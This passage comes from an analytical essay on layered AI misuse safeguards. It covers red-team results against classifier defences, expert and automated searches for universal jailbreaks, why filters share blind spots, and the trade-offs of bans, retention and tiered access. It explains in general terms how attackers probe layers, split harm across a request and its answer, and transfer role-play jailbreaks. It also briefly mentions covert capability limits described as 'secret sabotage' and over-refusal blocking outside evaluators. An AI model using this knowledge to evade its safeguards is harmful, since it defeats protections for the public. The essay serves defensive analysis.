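Two rates can differ even if their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is useful. If the separate classifiers and the single classifier were equally easy to break, the 15 vulnerabilities found in the two systems would be spread over the queries at random, and the single classifier would have two or fewer of them about 25% of the time. The results are consistent with the study's conclusion that the single classifier roughly halved the rate, but also with no improvement.

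The evidence of improvement is stronger when the three newer versions are counted together. Red teams found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to these versions, or 0.8 per 100,000. If all four versions were equally easy to break, red teams would find 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities in the older version, which used separate classifiers, only 4% to 5% of the time. Anthropic therefore probably improved its defence, but we can't tell from these counts which change was responsible.

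The test conditions changed along with the defences. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two versions guarded Opus 4, and the final system guarded Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the two-stage version and the final system, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with rubrics, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and shifted more of the money to universal attacks. Better preparation and larger rewards should have helped the attackers, so the lower rates may understate the improvement, although the new questions could have been easier or harder.

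Queries are also not independent of one another, which violates an assumption of the Poisson calculation. One participant may send thousands of variations on the same idea, and a good idea may produce several vulnerabilities. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

Comparing the systems by the time participants needed gives different results from comparing them by rates. Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers passed on all eight questions, and participants estimated that these took 27 hours on average to develop. The only such attack on the single classifier took 100 hours. The two-stage version had almost the same rate of high-risk vulnerabilities as the single classifier, but participants found them faster, in 33 hours on average. The one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find. These averages are rough because there were few successes and the times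 were self-reported, but they are closer than the rates to the measure of search effort that a threat model needs.

The final system also refused less ordinary traffic than the separate classifiers (0.05%, compared with 0.073%) and used about 3.5% as much computing power. A developer could reasonably prefer it even if it were no harder to break.

### What a null result supports

During about 1,736 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. With no such jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, the 3/n rule given earlier puts the rate below about 1.5 per 100,000 attempts.

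This is not low enough to show that the final system is better on this measure than the oldest one. Against the separate classifiers, four attacks passed on all eight questions, or about 0.6 per 100,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce no such attack about 32% of the time.

The limit also applies only to the mix of attempts in the test. Participants testing the two-stage version also failed to get all eight answers in full detail, so the rule would put the rate below about 0.5 per 100,000. Yet the experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version. The limit could be correct for the participants' attempts and still not show what the experts could do, because the experts made different attempts.

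Automation also makes such totals less impressive. The search that Davies and colleagues ran against Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries, more than all the participants combined sent to the two-stage version. Their program chose later queries using the results of earlier ones, so its chance of success varied between attempts and the 3/n rule would not apply.

The hours spent on the final system add up to roughly one person's work for a year, which is also little by the standards of a determined attacker. Ten people working full time, the size of a class 3 group in RAND's classification, would put in as many hours in less than five weeks. Someone who found a universal jailbreak and could sell it for more than $35,000 would have a financial reason not to report it.

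None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the models on its leaderboard, so the rate for that mix of attacks is probably below 0.2%. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak above $14,200, which is too strong if it refers to the average cost. At a rate of 0.2%, 1,500 attacks would include three universal jailbreaks on average, at about $4,700 each, but would still include none about 5% of the time.

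The comparison between models is more informative because all four faced the same attack method. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even $4,700 would be roughly 17 times the Gemini figure. FAR.AI describes its attacks as basic and says that meeting its standard does not make a model secure.

OpenAI reports that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would take a single GPU about 80 years. That is a large search, but computing time alone is not enough to calculate a limit on the miss rate. The calculation also requires the number of attempts and successes, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack that the program could generate.

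### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested. In two tests six months apart, both on requests related to biological misuse, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The institute does not name the two systems. It expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the second one.

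The experts spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public, and the seven hours developing a new attack. A measurement of expert time can therefore quickly become out of date. If somebody publishes the new attack, the next attacker may need only minutes to repeat it, unless the developer has already fixed the weakness.

A single search also gives only a rough estimate of the average time needed to find a universal jailbreak. If experts find them at a constant average rate, a first success after seven hours is compatible with an average anywhere from about two to 280 hours. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two tests. If both systems were equally hard to break, there would be only about a 2% chance of the later search taking at least 40 times as long as the earlier one.

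The subject of the request can matter as much as the system. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) gave jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. One reason for the gap is that developers design some monitors for a single category of misuse, so requests in other categories go through fewer layers. A stack that takes seven hours to break with questions about biology may therefore take much less time with questions about another subject.

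More capable models do not necessarily take experts longer to break. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing them.

In 2026, the institute tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. These included multi-turn conversations in which the model acted as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

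OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure applies to the safeguards before those updates. It also does not show that GPT-5.5 was easier to break than the unnamed system that took seven hours, because the tests covered different subjects and the difference is small given only one search per system.

Counting only expert hours leaves out the work that computers do. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a report by the New York Times, describes four of the institute's experts testing a chatbot that refused their requests for dangerous biological information. They used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them a detailed answer. Besides the experts' time, an attacker would also need the algorithm,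 the computing power, and accounts that could send thousands of suspicious messages without the service banning them.

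## Why layers share weaknesses, and what diversity removes

Two safeguards may miss the same attacks because they use the same AI model, were trained on the same data, follow the same written definition of harm, or receive the same part of an exchange. They may also share a supplier or testers. The usual remedy is diversity, which means making layers different so that they miss different attacks. But some differences that look large hardly change which attacks get through.

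### Littlewood and Miller's result

Eckhardt and Lee's model of hard inputs assumes that developers build every layer by the same method, so an input that is hard for one layer tends to be hard for the rest. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to layers built by different methods. Let θA(x) be the chance that a layer built by method A misses attack x, and let θB(x) be the same chance for method B. If the developers work separately, the chance that both layers miss x is θA(x) × θB(x). Averaged over all the attacks, this gives:

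P(both miss) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the pair does better than independent layers would. If both layers use the same method, the covariance becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, and so cannot be negative.

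Mixing methods can help even when the covariance is positive. Since (θA − θB)² is never negative, the average of θA × θB can't exceed the midpoint between the averages of θA² and θB². A mixed pair's joint miss rate is therefore no higher than the midpoint between the rates for a pair of A layers and a pair of B layers. If those two rates are equal, the mixed pair is at least as good as either same-method pair.

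If method B is much worse than method A, however, two A layers may be better than a mixed pair. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Modelling software design diversity* that the best pair may contain neither of the two best methods, because two weaker methods may differ more in what they miss. A developer who picks the two filters with the best individual scores could therefore choose the wrong pair.

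Negative covariance is possible, but there is little evidence of it in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived, and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

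### Layers with opposite strengths

A designer who knows which attacks get past one layer can choose another that is strong against them. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, call this tailored diversity and apply it to software that detects network intrusions. They recommend measuring each detector on each type of attack, because an overall average hides the differences that make two detectors a good pair.

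Suppose an AI service has one filter for requests and one for answers. The harm is visible in the request in half of all attacks and in the answer in the other half. The filters fail independently within each type of attack.

| Where the harm is visible | Share of attacks | Missed by request filter | Missed by answer filter | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the request | 50% | 2% | 18% | 0.36% |
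| In the answer | 50% | 18% | 2% | 0.36% |
| All attacks | 100% | 10% | 10% | 0.36% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates predicts a joint miss rate of 1%, but the actual rate is 0.36%, so the covariance is −0.64 percentage points. Two request filters built separately by the same method would have a joint miss rate of 1.64%, more than four times the 0.36% rate.

Now suppose that one attack in 100 is of a third type, where the harm is visible only to someone who reads the request and the answer together. The other 99% of attacks are still split equally between the first two types. Each filter misses 90% of the third type, so its overall miss rate rises to 10.8%, and the joint miss rate rises to about 1.17%.

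That is exactly 10.8% × 10.8%, so the covariance is zero. A developer who tested the filters on this mix of attacks would conclude that they fail independently. But an attacker who sent only the third type would get past both filters 81% of the time. In the total, the filters' opposite strengths on common attacks cancel out their shared weakness on rare ones.

Testing by type would reveal the problem if the testers had thought of the third type. It also puts an upper limit on the joint miss rate without assuming that the filters fail independently within each type. For each type, the two filters together can't miss more than the better filter misses alone, so the joint miss rate is at most 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 90%, or about 2.9%. The overall miss rates alone would give a limit of 10.8%.

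### The same partial view

Anthropic's older defence, which used separate input and output classifiers, had a blind spot much like the third type in the example. In some of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues found, the answer looked harmless without the request, and in others the request looked harmless until the model began to respond. Improving either classifier alone would still have left it without the other half of the exchange.

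The single classifier that replaced them, called an exchange classifier, checks the request first, then reads the answer in small batches as the model produces it, with the request still in view. It was trained as an input classifier and had no special training for reading answers. Seeing the request alongside the answer may therefore explain part of the fall in red-team successes.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the two separate classifiers, but it refused 0.038% of ordinary traffic, compared with their 0.073%. Replacing two layers with one appears to have reduced both missed attacks and false refusals. Cunningham and colleagues note that a developer could add an output classifier for defence in depth, but they tested the exchange classifier alone.

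### The same model and training data

Layers built from the same AI model may share its mistakes. Using different models may not be enough to prevent this, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies have errors in common. Cunningham and colleagues found that changing what a layer reads also helps.

They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a harm score as a weighted sum of the numbers inside a running model, using learned weights. The probe read these numbers from Claude Sonnet 4, the model it was protecting. They compared it with two external classifiers, separate language models that read the text of the exchange. The larger came from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller from an internal Anthropic model about a third of the size.

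The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these exchanges had been used to train the classifiers. The researchers set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats, so that none could look better by refusing more.

| Defence | Result on the red-team exchanges |
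|---|---|
| Probe alone | About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, fewer than with the smaller classifier and nearly as few as with the larger |
| Both external classifiers | Modest improvement over either alone |
| Probe and larger classifier | Fewest successful attacks, well below either alone |

The researchers also compared how the classifiers ranked the attacks by suspiciousness. The larger external classifier's ranking agreed more with the other external classifier's than with the probe's. The probe had been trained on about a quarter of the same examples, so sharing data did not prevent it from adding something new. It also ran inside the model it was protecting, and a designer might have expected that to make it the least useful addition.

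Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* also argues for using a probe on the grounds that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its output. The 7,000 exchanges do not test this claim, because nobody adapted the attacks in them to the probe. If red-teamers developed those attacks against classifiers that read text, the comparison may favour the probe.

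The combined scores also differ from a joint miss rate. Each pair's score was a weighted average of two classifiers' scores, so two moderately high scores could together lead to a refusal, while a very low score from one classifier could cancel out a high score from the other. The researchers chose the weights using the same attacks on which they reported results, which could make every pair look better than it is. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier, so choosing the weights this way probably made little difference to the best result.

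In Anthropic's final system, the external classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so an attacker who evades the probe faces no second layer. The system therefore lacks the protection of a stack in which either layer can block an attack. To compensate, the developer can set the probe to flag even slightly suspicious exchanges. In a month's trial with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic.

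### Why attacks transfer between separately trained models

The same attack can work on models that have no code or supplier in common, and research on image recognition offers an explanation. Researchers had known for years that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, could make a model misidentify it, and that the altered picture would often fool other models too. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the models were responding to real patterns in the data. Some of these patterns help identify an object but are so faint that a small change to the picture can reverse them.

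They tested this by altering pictures until a model misidentified them, then labelling each picture with the model's wrong answer. A picture of a dog, for example, might still look like a dog but have the label "cat". They trained a new model on these pictures alone and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels. On a set with ten kinds of object, the new model identified about 63% correctly, far above the 10% expected from guessing. The training labels looked wrong to people, so the new model must have learned from the faint patterns.

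If the patterns are in the data, separately trained models can learn the same ones and be vulnerable to the same changes. Ilyas and colleagues found that the types of model that learned best from the faint patterns were also the most vulnerable to transferred attacks. This is stronger evidence of a common cause than transfer alone, though it comes from image models much simpler than today's language models.

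Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, tested 33 jailbreaks on 20 openly available language models. They found that attacks transferred more often between models with similar internal representations of harmless prompts. They then trained one model to imitate another on harmless prompts only. The two models' representations became more similar and attacks transferred more often, which suggests that the similarity helps cause transfer.

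Some jailbreaks transferred between models much more readily than others. Those that asked a model to adopt a character transferred more often than those that used ciphers, perhaps because models learn similar ideas about characters but differ in how well they handle unusual codes. Using a different model may therefore stop some attacks but do little against others. Training one filter to imitate another is a cheap way to build it, but these results suggest that it could also make the filters more alike.

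### The same definition of harm

An omission in the written constitution behind Anthropic's classifiers would probably leave the same gap in the probe, even though the probe reads different information. The probe learned from the same examples as the classifiers, and one of the classifiers scored those examples for it.

A test based on the same constitution would not find the gap. The developer can instead ask people with different expertise to review the document or write part of it independently. Littlewood and colleagues recommend such reviews for software requirements. They also note that writing a specification for several teams can improve it, because ambiguities would lead the teams to build programs that produce different results.

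Keeping teams apart can also introduce mistakes. Airbus used deliberately different software in the flight controls of its A320. Boeing used different types of processor in its 777 but decided against different software. Separate programs would have required limits on communication between software engineers and system engineers, and Boeing relied on that communication to catch mistakes in the requirements. A developer of AI safeguards faces a similar choice, because engineers who aren't allowed to discuss their work can't warn each other about a gap in the policy.

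### The same supplier, platform or credentials

Copies of one product usually fail in the same way. When the first Ariane 5 rocket flew in 1996, a software error shut down its backup computer and then its primary computer. The backup could have taken over if a wire had broken in the primary, but it could not protect against an error in software that both computers ran.

Littlewood and Strigini use the internet's 13 root name servers to show that the value of duplication depends on the attack. Computers rely on these servers to find addresses, and the service can continue even if only one works. A fire is unlikely to reach servers in different places. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server needs about 13 times as much work as for one. But if all 13 run software with the same flaw, an attacker who breaks into one can break into the rest with little extra effort. If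 an attacker can corrupt the whole service from any one server, 13 servers are worse than one, because the attacker has 13 places to start.

Diversity removes a shared weakness only if the layers differ in what the attacker would exploit. Putting servers in different cities protects against fires but not against a software flaw, and running different software does not help if one administrator's password opens every server. In an AI service, the request filter, the answer filter and the account checks might use different models but share a control panel where one administrator can turn them all off. Anyone who stole that administrator's login could disable all three layers at once, so the developer would gain more from requiring a separate login for each layer than from adding a fourth filter.

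### The same testers

Testing can make layers more alike even as it makes each one stronger. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks, all attacks are equally hard, and the layers fail independently, so 1% of attacks get past both. A team then tests both layers on the same half of all possible attacks and fixes every failure it finds.

Each layer now misses 5% of all attacks, and all of those misses fall in the untested half, where each layer still misses 10%. Their joint miss rate is therefore 0.5%, twice the 0.25% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. If a second team had tested the second layer on the other half instead, the layers would have had no failures in common.

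*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* assumes that testers recognise every failure and repair it perfectly. In its model, testing can make inputs more equal in difficulty, which reduces the correlation between programs' failures, or less equal, which increases it. The study does not settle what kind of testing would reliably make them more equal.

Shared testing was still worthwhile in the example because it halved the joint miss rate. The result is a reason to add different testers. For example, if Anthropic had fixed only the flaws that participants in its reward programme found, the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found for the two-stage classifiers would have remained.

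### Combinations of weak defences

Anthropic's probe and classifier worked better together than apart, but an earlier study of image recognition shows that weak defences can remain weak in combination. In *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combinations. Two had parts chosen to work well together, and the third combined three detectors that other researchers had developed separately.

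An adaptive attacker defeated all three combinations with only small changes to the pictures. The separately developed detectors each looked for signs of tampering differently, but this did not force the attacker to make changes large enough to stand out.

He and colleagues gave the attacker detailed knowledge of the defences, which a program could use to work out which changes would fool every part at once. Someone attacking a commercial AI service usually knows much less and may lose the account after repeated attempts, so the study doesn't show that Anthropic's combination would be equally easy to defeat. It still shows why the improvement on 7,000 existing attacks is weaker evidence than the later red-teaming, in which people could adapt to the defence.

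### Seven ways to train safer models

The same problem arises when developers combine methods for making AI models behave safely. Dung and Mai checked seven of these methods against seven general problems that could make them fail. The table shows how many of these problems they marked as applying to each method.

| Method | How it works | Problems that apply | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training rewards the preferred ones | 5 | 0 |
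| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter patterns inside the model linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and a new system learns from the combined work | 2 | 0 |
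| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training may all fail if a model's abilities grow suddenly or far beyond its supervisors', if it learns early to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. They may also fail if narrow training on something harmful, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave more widely, or if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three methods alone would be risky.

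The other two problems are collusion between AI systems and the drawbacks of making a system safe, such as reduced performance, which a company may refuse to accept. These drawbacks are the only problem that Dung and Mai definitely attribute to Scientist AI. They expect it to be less capable than conventionally trained models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it even if it were safe.

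Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the two techniques share only one problem in the table, bad behaviour in new situations. A formal result suggests that debate could expose a deceptive model under ideal conditions, and representation engineering does not depend on a human judge. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning about each method and reading earlier research, not by measurement, and they describe their analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain. A mark in their table means that a problem gives a method a real chance of failing. The table doesn't show how large that chance is, or whether two methods with the same mark would fail in the same case, so nobody can calculate a joint miss rate from it.

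Some entries also conflict with the text. The table lists iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion, but the discussion says it may be prone to both. A later summary says that representation engineering avoids bad behaviour in new situations, but the table and main discussion list this as one of its problems. The comparison is most useful as a list of conditions to test, beginning with bad behaviour in new situations, which threatens six of the seven methods.

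### The costs of added layers

Every layer that can block a request may also block legitimate ones. If ten layers each independently refuse 1% of legitimate requests, together they refuse 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. To keep the total at 1%, each layer could refuse only about 0.1%, and a filter made that much more lenient usually misses more attacks.

If all ten layers refused the same 1% of legitimate requests, the total would still be 1%. Ideally, then, layers would miss different attacks but refuse the same legitimate requests. However, diverse layers may also differ in which legitimate requests they refuse. Anthropic's probe, for instance, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, even though each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. An average over ordinary users could therefore hide a higher refusal rate for biologists and chemists.

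The amount of computation an extra layer needs varies greatly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 calculations for each piece of text, while a separate small language model would need about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Building different layers takes more work than copying one, but a different second layer may still be worthwhile. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which a second version of a program masked about 70% of the first version's failures. Even if the second version doubles the development cost, making a single program equally reliable could cost more, because each remaining fault tends to be harder to find than the last. The second version can sometimes be simpler if it only has to take over in an emergency.

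Extra protection can also make a system less secure. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) made this argument about guards at nuclear sites. One of the new guards might be a traitor. Guards may also become less careful if they expect somebody else to notice a problem, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

Suppose each guard has one chance in 1,000 of being a traitor, and a single traitor can open the vault. The chance of at least one traitor is about 1% with ten guards and about 9.5% with 100. The added guards might still stop more outsiders, so the site's managers have to decide whether outsiders or insiders are the greater danger.

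One reply is that this depends on what each guard can do alone. If the vault opens only when two guards use separate keys, one traitor can't open it alone. An AI filter that can only block requests can't let through an attack that another layer would have stopped. But a filter that stores private conversations or holds a password to other systems may give an attacker a new way in, so developers should give each layer only the access it needs.

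Adding a software filter might make the people who maintain the other filters careless, even though those filters work as before. A developer who trusts the new filter could also try to please customers by relaxing the model's own refusals. If the filter stops half of the attacks that reach it, but the relaxed model lets through three times as many as before, successful attacks rise by half.

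## Defending when the layers stay correlated

A developer may be unable to make its layers different enough to stop a determined attacker. It can still make the search for a joint bypass take more time and resources, and reduce what an attacker gains by finding one.

### Withholding feedback

Some commercial services still reveal which layer blocked a request. This lets an attacker work on one layer at a time, so McKenzie and colleagues recommend that every refusal have the same format and take the same time, whichever layer produces it.

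The timing of a refusal can reveal which layer produced it, because an input filter can block a request before the model has written anything, while an output filter needs at least part of an answer. To hide the difference, a service has to delay its early refusals. It also has to hold back each answer until the output filter has finished, because an answer that stops halfway shows that the request got past the earlier layers. The service would seem slower to users who are used to seeing text appear as the model writes it.

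McKenzie and colleagues also recommend keeping filter models strictly separate from publicly available ones. An attacker with a copy of a filter can practise on it without the developer noticing. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because attacks developed on similar systems can also work on the filter. An attacker might also record which requests the real filter blocks and use those records to train an imitation to practise on.

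Even if a service gives the same refusal whichever layer blocks a request, an attacker can tell whether an attempt succeeded. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, needs only the service's external responses. Hiding which layer blocked a request would probably not have stopped the attack.

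A developer could go further and hide that a safeguard acted at all, but this also misleads honest users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its documentation said that the model would give less effective help with some research on advanced AI, without telling the user. AI researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Within two days of the release, Anthropic had promised to make these limits visible. The company said in a statement to Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

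The hidden limits concerned AI research, not cyber attacks or weapons, but any safeguard that acts without notice creates the same problem for honest users. If a model gives a poor answer without explanation, they can't tell whether to rephrase the question, appeal or use another product. Notifying users that a safeguard has acted, but not which one, would give them most of the information they need while revealing less to attackers.

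### Bans and monitoring across requests

A long search usually produces many failed attempts, and each gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker. Suppose that each time a filter flags a query, the service has a 1 in 10,000 chance of banning the account. An honest user with a few false flags is unlikely to be banned, but an attacker whose search produces 100,000 flags has only about a 0.005% chance of finishing it on one account (0.9999^100,000).

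But the attacker can open another account after each ban and continue from the same point if they kept a record of what worked. The search then takes ten accounts on average. The table shows how this number changes with the chance of a ban, and what happens to an honest user whose work triggers 20 false flags.

| Chance of a ban for each flag | Chance that one account survives 100,000 flags | Average number of accounts the attacker loses | Chance that the honest user loses the account |
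|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.002% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 1 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 10 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero | 100 | 2% |

How much ten bans hinder an attacker depends on the price of an account. If a new account costs $20, ten bans add $200 to the cost of the search. If opening one requires a verified organisation and costs the attacker $5,000, they add $50,000. For comparison, the UK institute's search against Anthropic's classifiers cost about $330 on accounts exempt from bans.

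Banning accounts at random also punishes honest users. If the service instead suspends any account that reaches 1,000 flags, an honest user with 20 flags is safe, and the attacker needs about 100 accounts. If monitors can recognise that those 100 accounts are sending variations of the same request, the service can close them all together. This batch-level monitoring removes much of the benefit of spreading a search over many accounts.

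To compare requests, a service has to keep them for a while. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required requests and answers for Fable 5 and similarly capable models to be kept for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had previously provided for no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests, including searches that try hundreds of slight variations. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless when each request is viewed alone. Staff can't read the stored conversations by default, and a log records every time a reviewer gains access.

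Somebody could steal or misuse retained sensitive data, and some customers object to retention. In August 2026, OpenAI was still testing an alternative, Private Safety Processing, with the first customers to use it. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it is meant to identify misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, while customers keep their guarantee of zero data retention. If it works, it would remove much of the objection to retention.

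When attackers search for a working attack on a copy of the filters or on a similar system, monitoring has no effect on the search. The monitors then have to detect the successful attack itself, which has already passed the real-time layers.

### Checks that do not read the request

A filter that reads the same text as the others will probably perform poorly on the same attacks. An account check uses different information, so it can be useful even if it is much less accurate.

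In the earlier example of easy and hard attacks, three filters had a joint miss rate of 7.5%. Adding a fourth filter of the same kind, with a 10% miss rate, would lower that to 6.9%. Adding instead an account check that stopped half of the easy attacks and half of the hard ones would lower it to 3.8%, while ten similar filters without the check would miss 3.9%.

The account check does so well because its failures are assumed to be independent of how hard the request is, which may not hold for long. The check might always stop the same half of attackers and never stop the rest. Those who can pass it still face only the three filters, and they are likely to include the richest and most patient. One way to pass the check is to use a stolen account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved business customers'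 stolen credentials, which the company finds hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour.

Tiered access can limit what a thief can do with a stolen account. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. Somebody who stole a researcher's login would still have to get past the cyber classifiers to use the model to attack a computer network. A single "trusted" status that removed every safeguard would be simpler to run but much more useful to a thief.

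Rate limits slow the attacker down. At 1,000 queries a day per account, a search as long as the UK institute's, which took 660,000 queries, would take almost two years on one account but less than a week on 100. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on the checks that stop one person from opening many accounts. A slower search also gives the developer more time to change the filters, which may force the attacker to repeat earlier work.

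### Fast repair

The developer of a hosted model can repair a safeguard for every customer at once, which helps most when an attacker needs many answers. Suppose an attacker needs 2,000 answers for a project and can ask 200 questions a day without attracting attention. If the developer notices and closes the bypass after two days, the attacker has a fifth of the answers, rather than all of them after ten days.

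An attacker can avoid this by asking all 2,000 questions within an hour from many accounts. Rate limits and monitoring make that harder, so they make fast repair more useful. An attacker can also keep a bypass unused until it is needed, so the developer may have no chance to notice it earlier.

A repair may also be too narrow. If the developer trains a filter to recognise only the reported attack, the rest of the hard attacks remain. CNAS distinguishes patching a particular jailbreak from correcting the safeguards more generally. A broader correction is likely to stop more variations but may also block more legitimate requests.

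In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary measures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, and said it was setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Both commitments cover its response to reports, which may come long after an attacker first uses a bypass. A record of the time from first use to repair would be better evidence, but a developer can only reconstruct it from stored traffic.

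### Limits on the damage

A developer can also design its safeguards so that most bypasses give an attacker little of value. Anthropic does this with a "safety margin", meaning that its classifiers block many probably harmless requests as well as clearly dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak may then reach only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

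Blocking more harmless requests frustrates honest users. To reduce this, Anthropic has a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer when the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and the user sees a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Some kinds of work triggered it far more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. An overcautious safeguard can also make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims.

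The fallback limits damage only if Opus 4.8 is safe to offer to people whose requests look suspicious. Opus 4.8 is probably easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, so the fallback depends on it being less capable, not better protected.

Access tiers limit the damage from a bypass if the public version of a model lacks the dangerous ability. But Fable 5, the public model, was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered with fewer safeguards to a small group of cyber defenders. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would therefore have given an attacker roughly what those defenders had. A separate, weaker model for the public would have been safer in this respect, but most customers would have lost abilities they were paying for.

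Some of the best limits on damage lie outside the AI service. CNAS suggests that if a jailbreak lets more people carry out cyber attacks, the government can help strengthen the systems they are likely to target. Anthropic gave its partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders, early access to its strongest models partly so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. Once a flaw is fixed, attackers can no longer use it, however many safeguards they bypass.

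### One strong layer or many weak ones

All these measures cost money that the developer could instead spend on strengthening its best layer. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025), Oscar Delaney argues that a single strong layer is sometimes the better choice.

He accepts much of the usual case for layers. The first improvements to any layer tend to be the cheapest, people with different skills can work on different layers, and a second layer may help if the first has an unnoticed flaw. A weak layer may also delay an attacker or raise an alarm.

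An intelligent attacker can probe every layer and aim at its weakest point. Delaney argues that a sufficiently capable attacker may get through any number of weaker layers with very little extra effort. For example, he says, no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would keep out a state that knows of unpublished software flaws. More layers also make a system harder to understand and create more connections for an attacker to exploit.

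In the replies beneath the essay, Chris Leong compared weak layers to six children standing in a line to stop a tank, which nobody would call defence in depth. Another commenter, zeshen, objected to Delaney's framing, having never seen defence in depth presented in safety engineering as a choice between many leaky barriers and one good one. Even an excellent barrier may fail, zeshen argued, so there should be another behind it. Delaney answered that resources are limited, so people still have to choose between a few stronger layers and many weaker ones.

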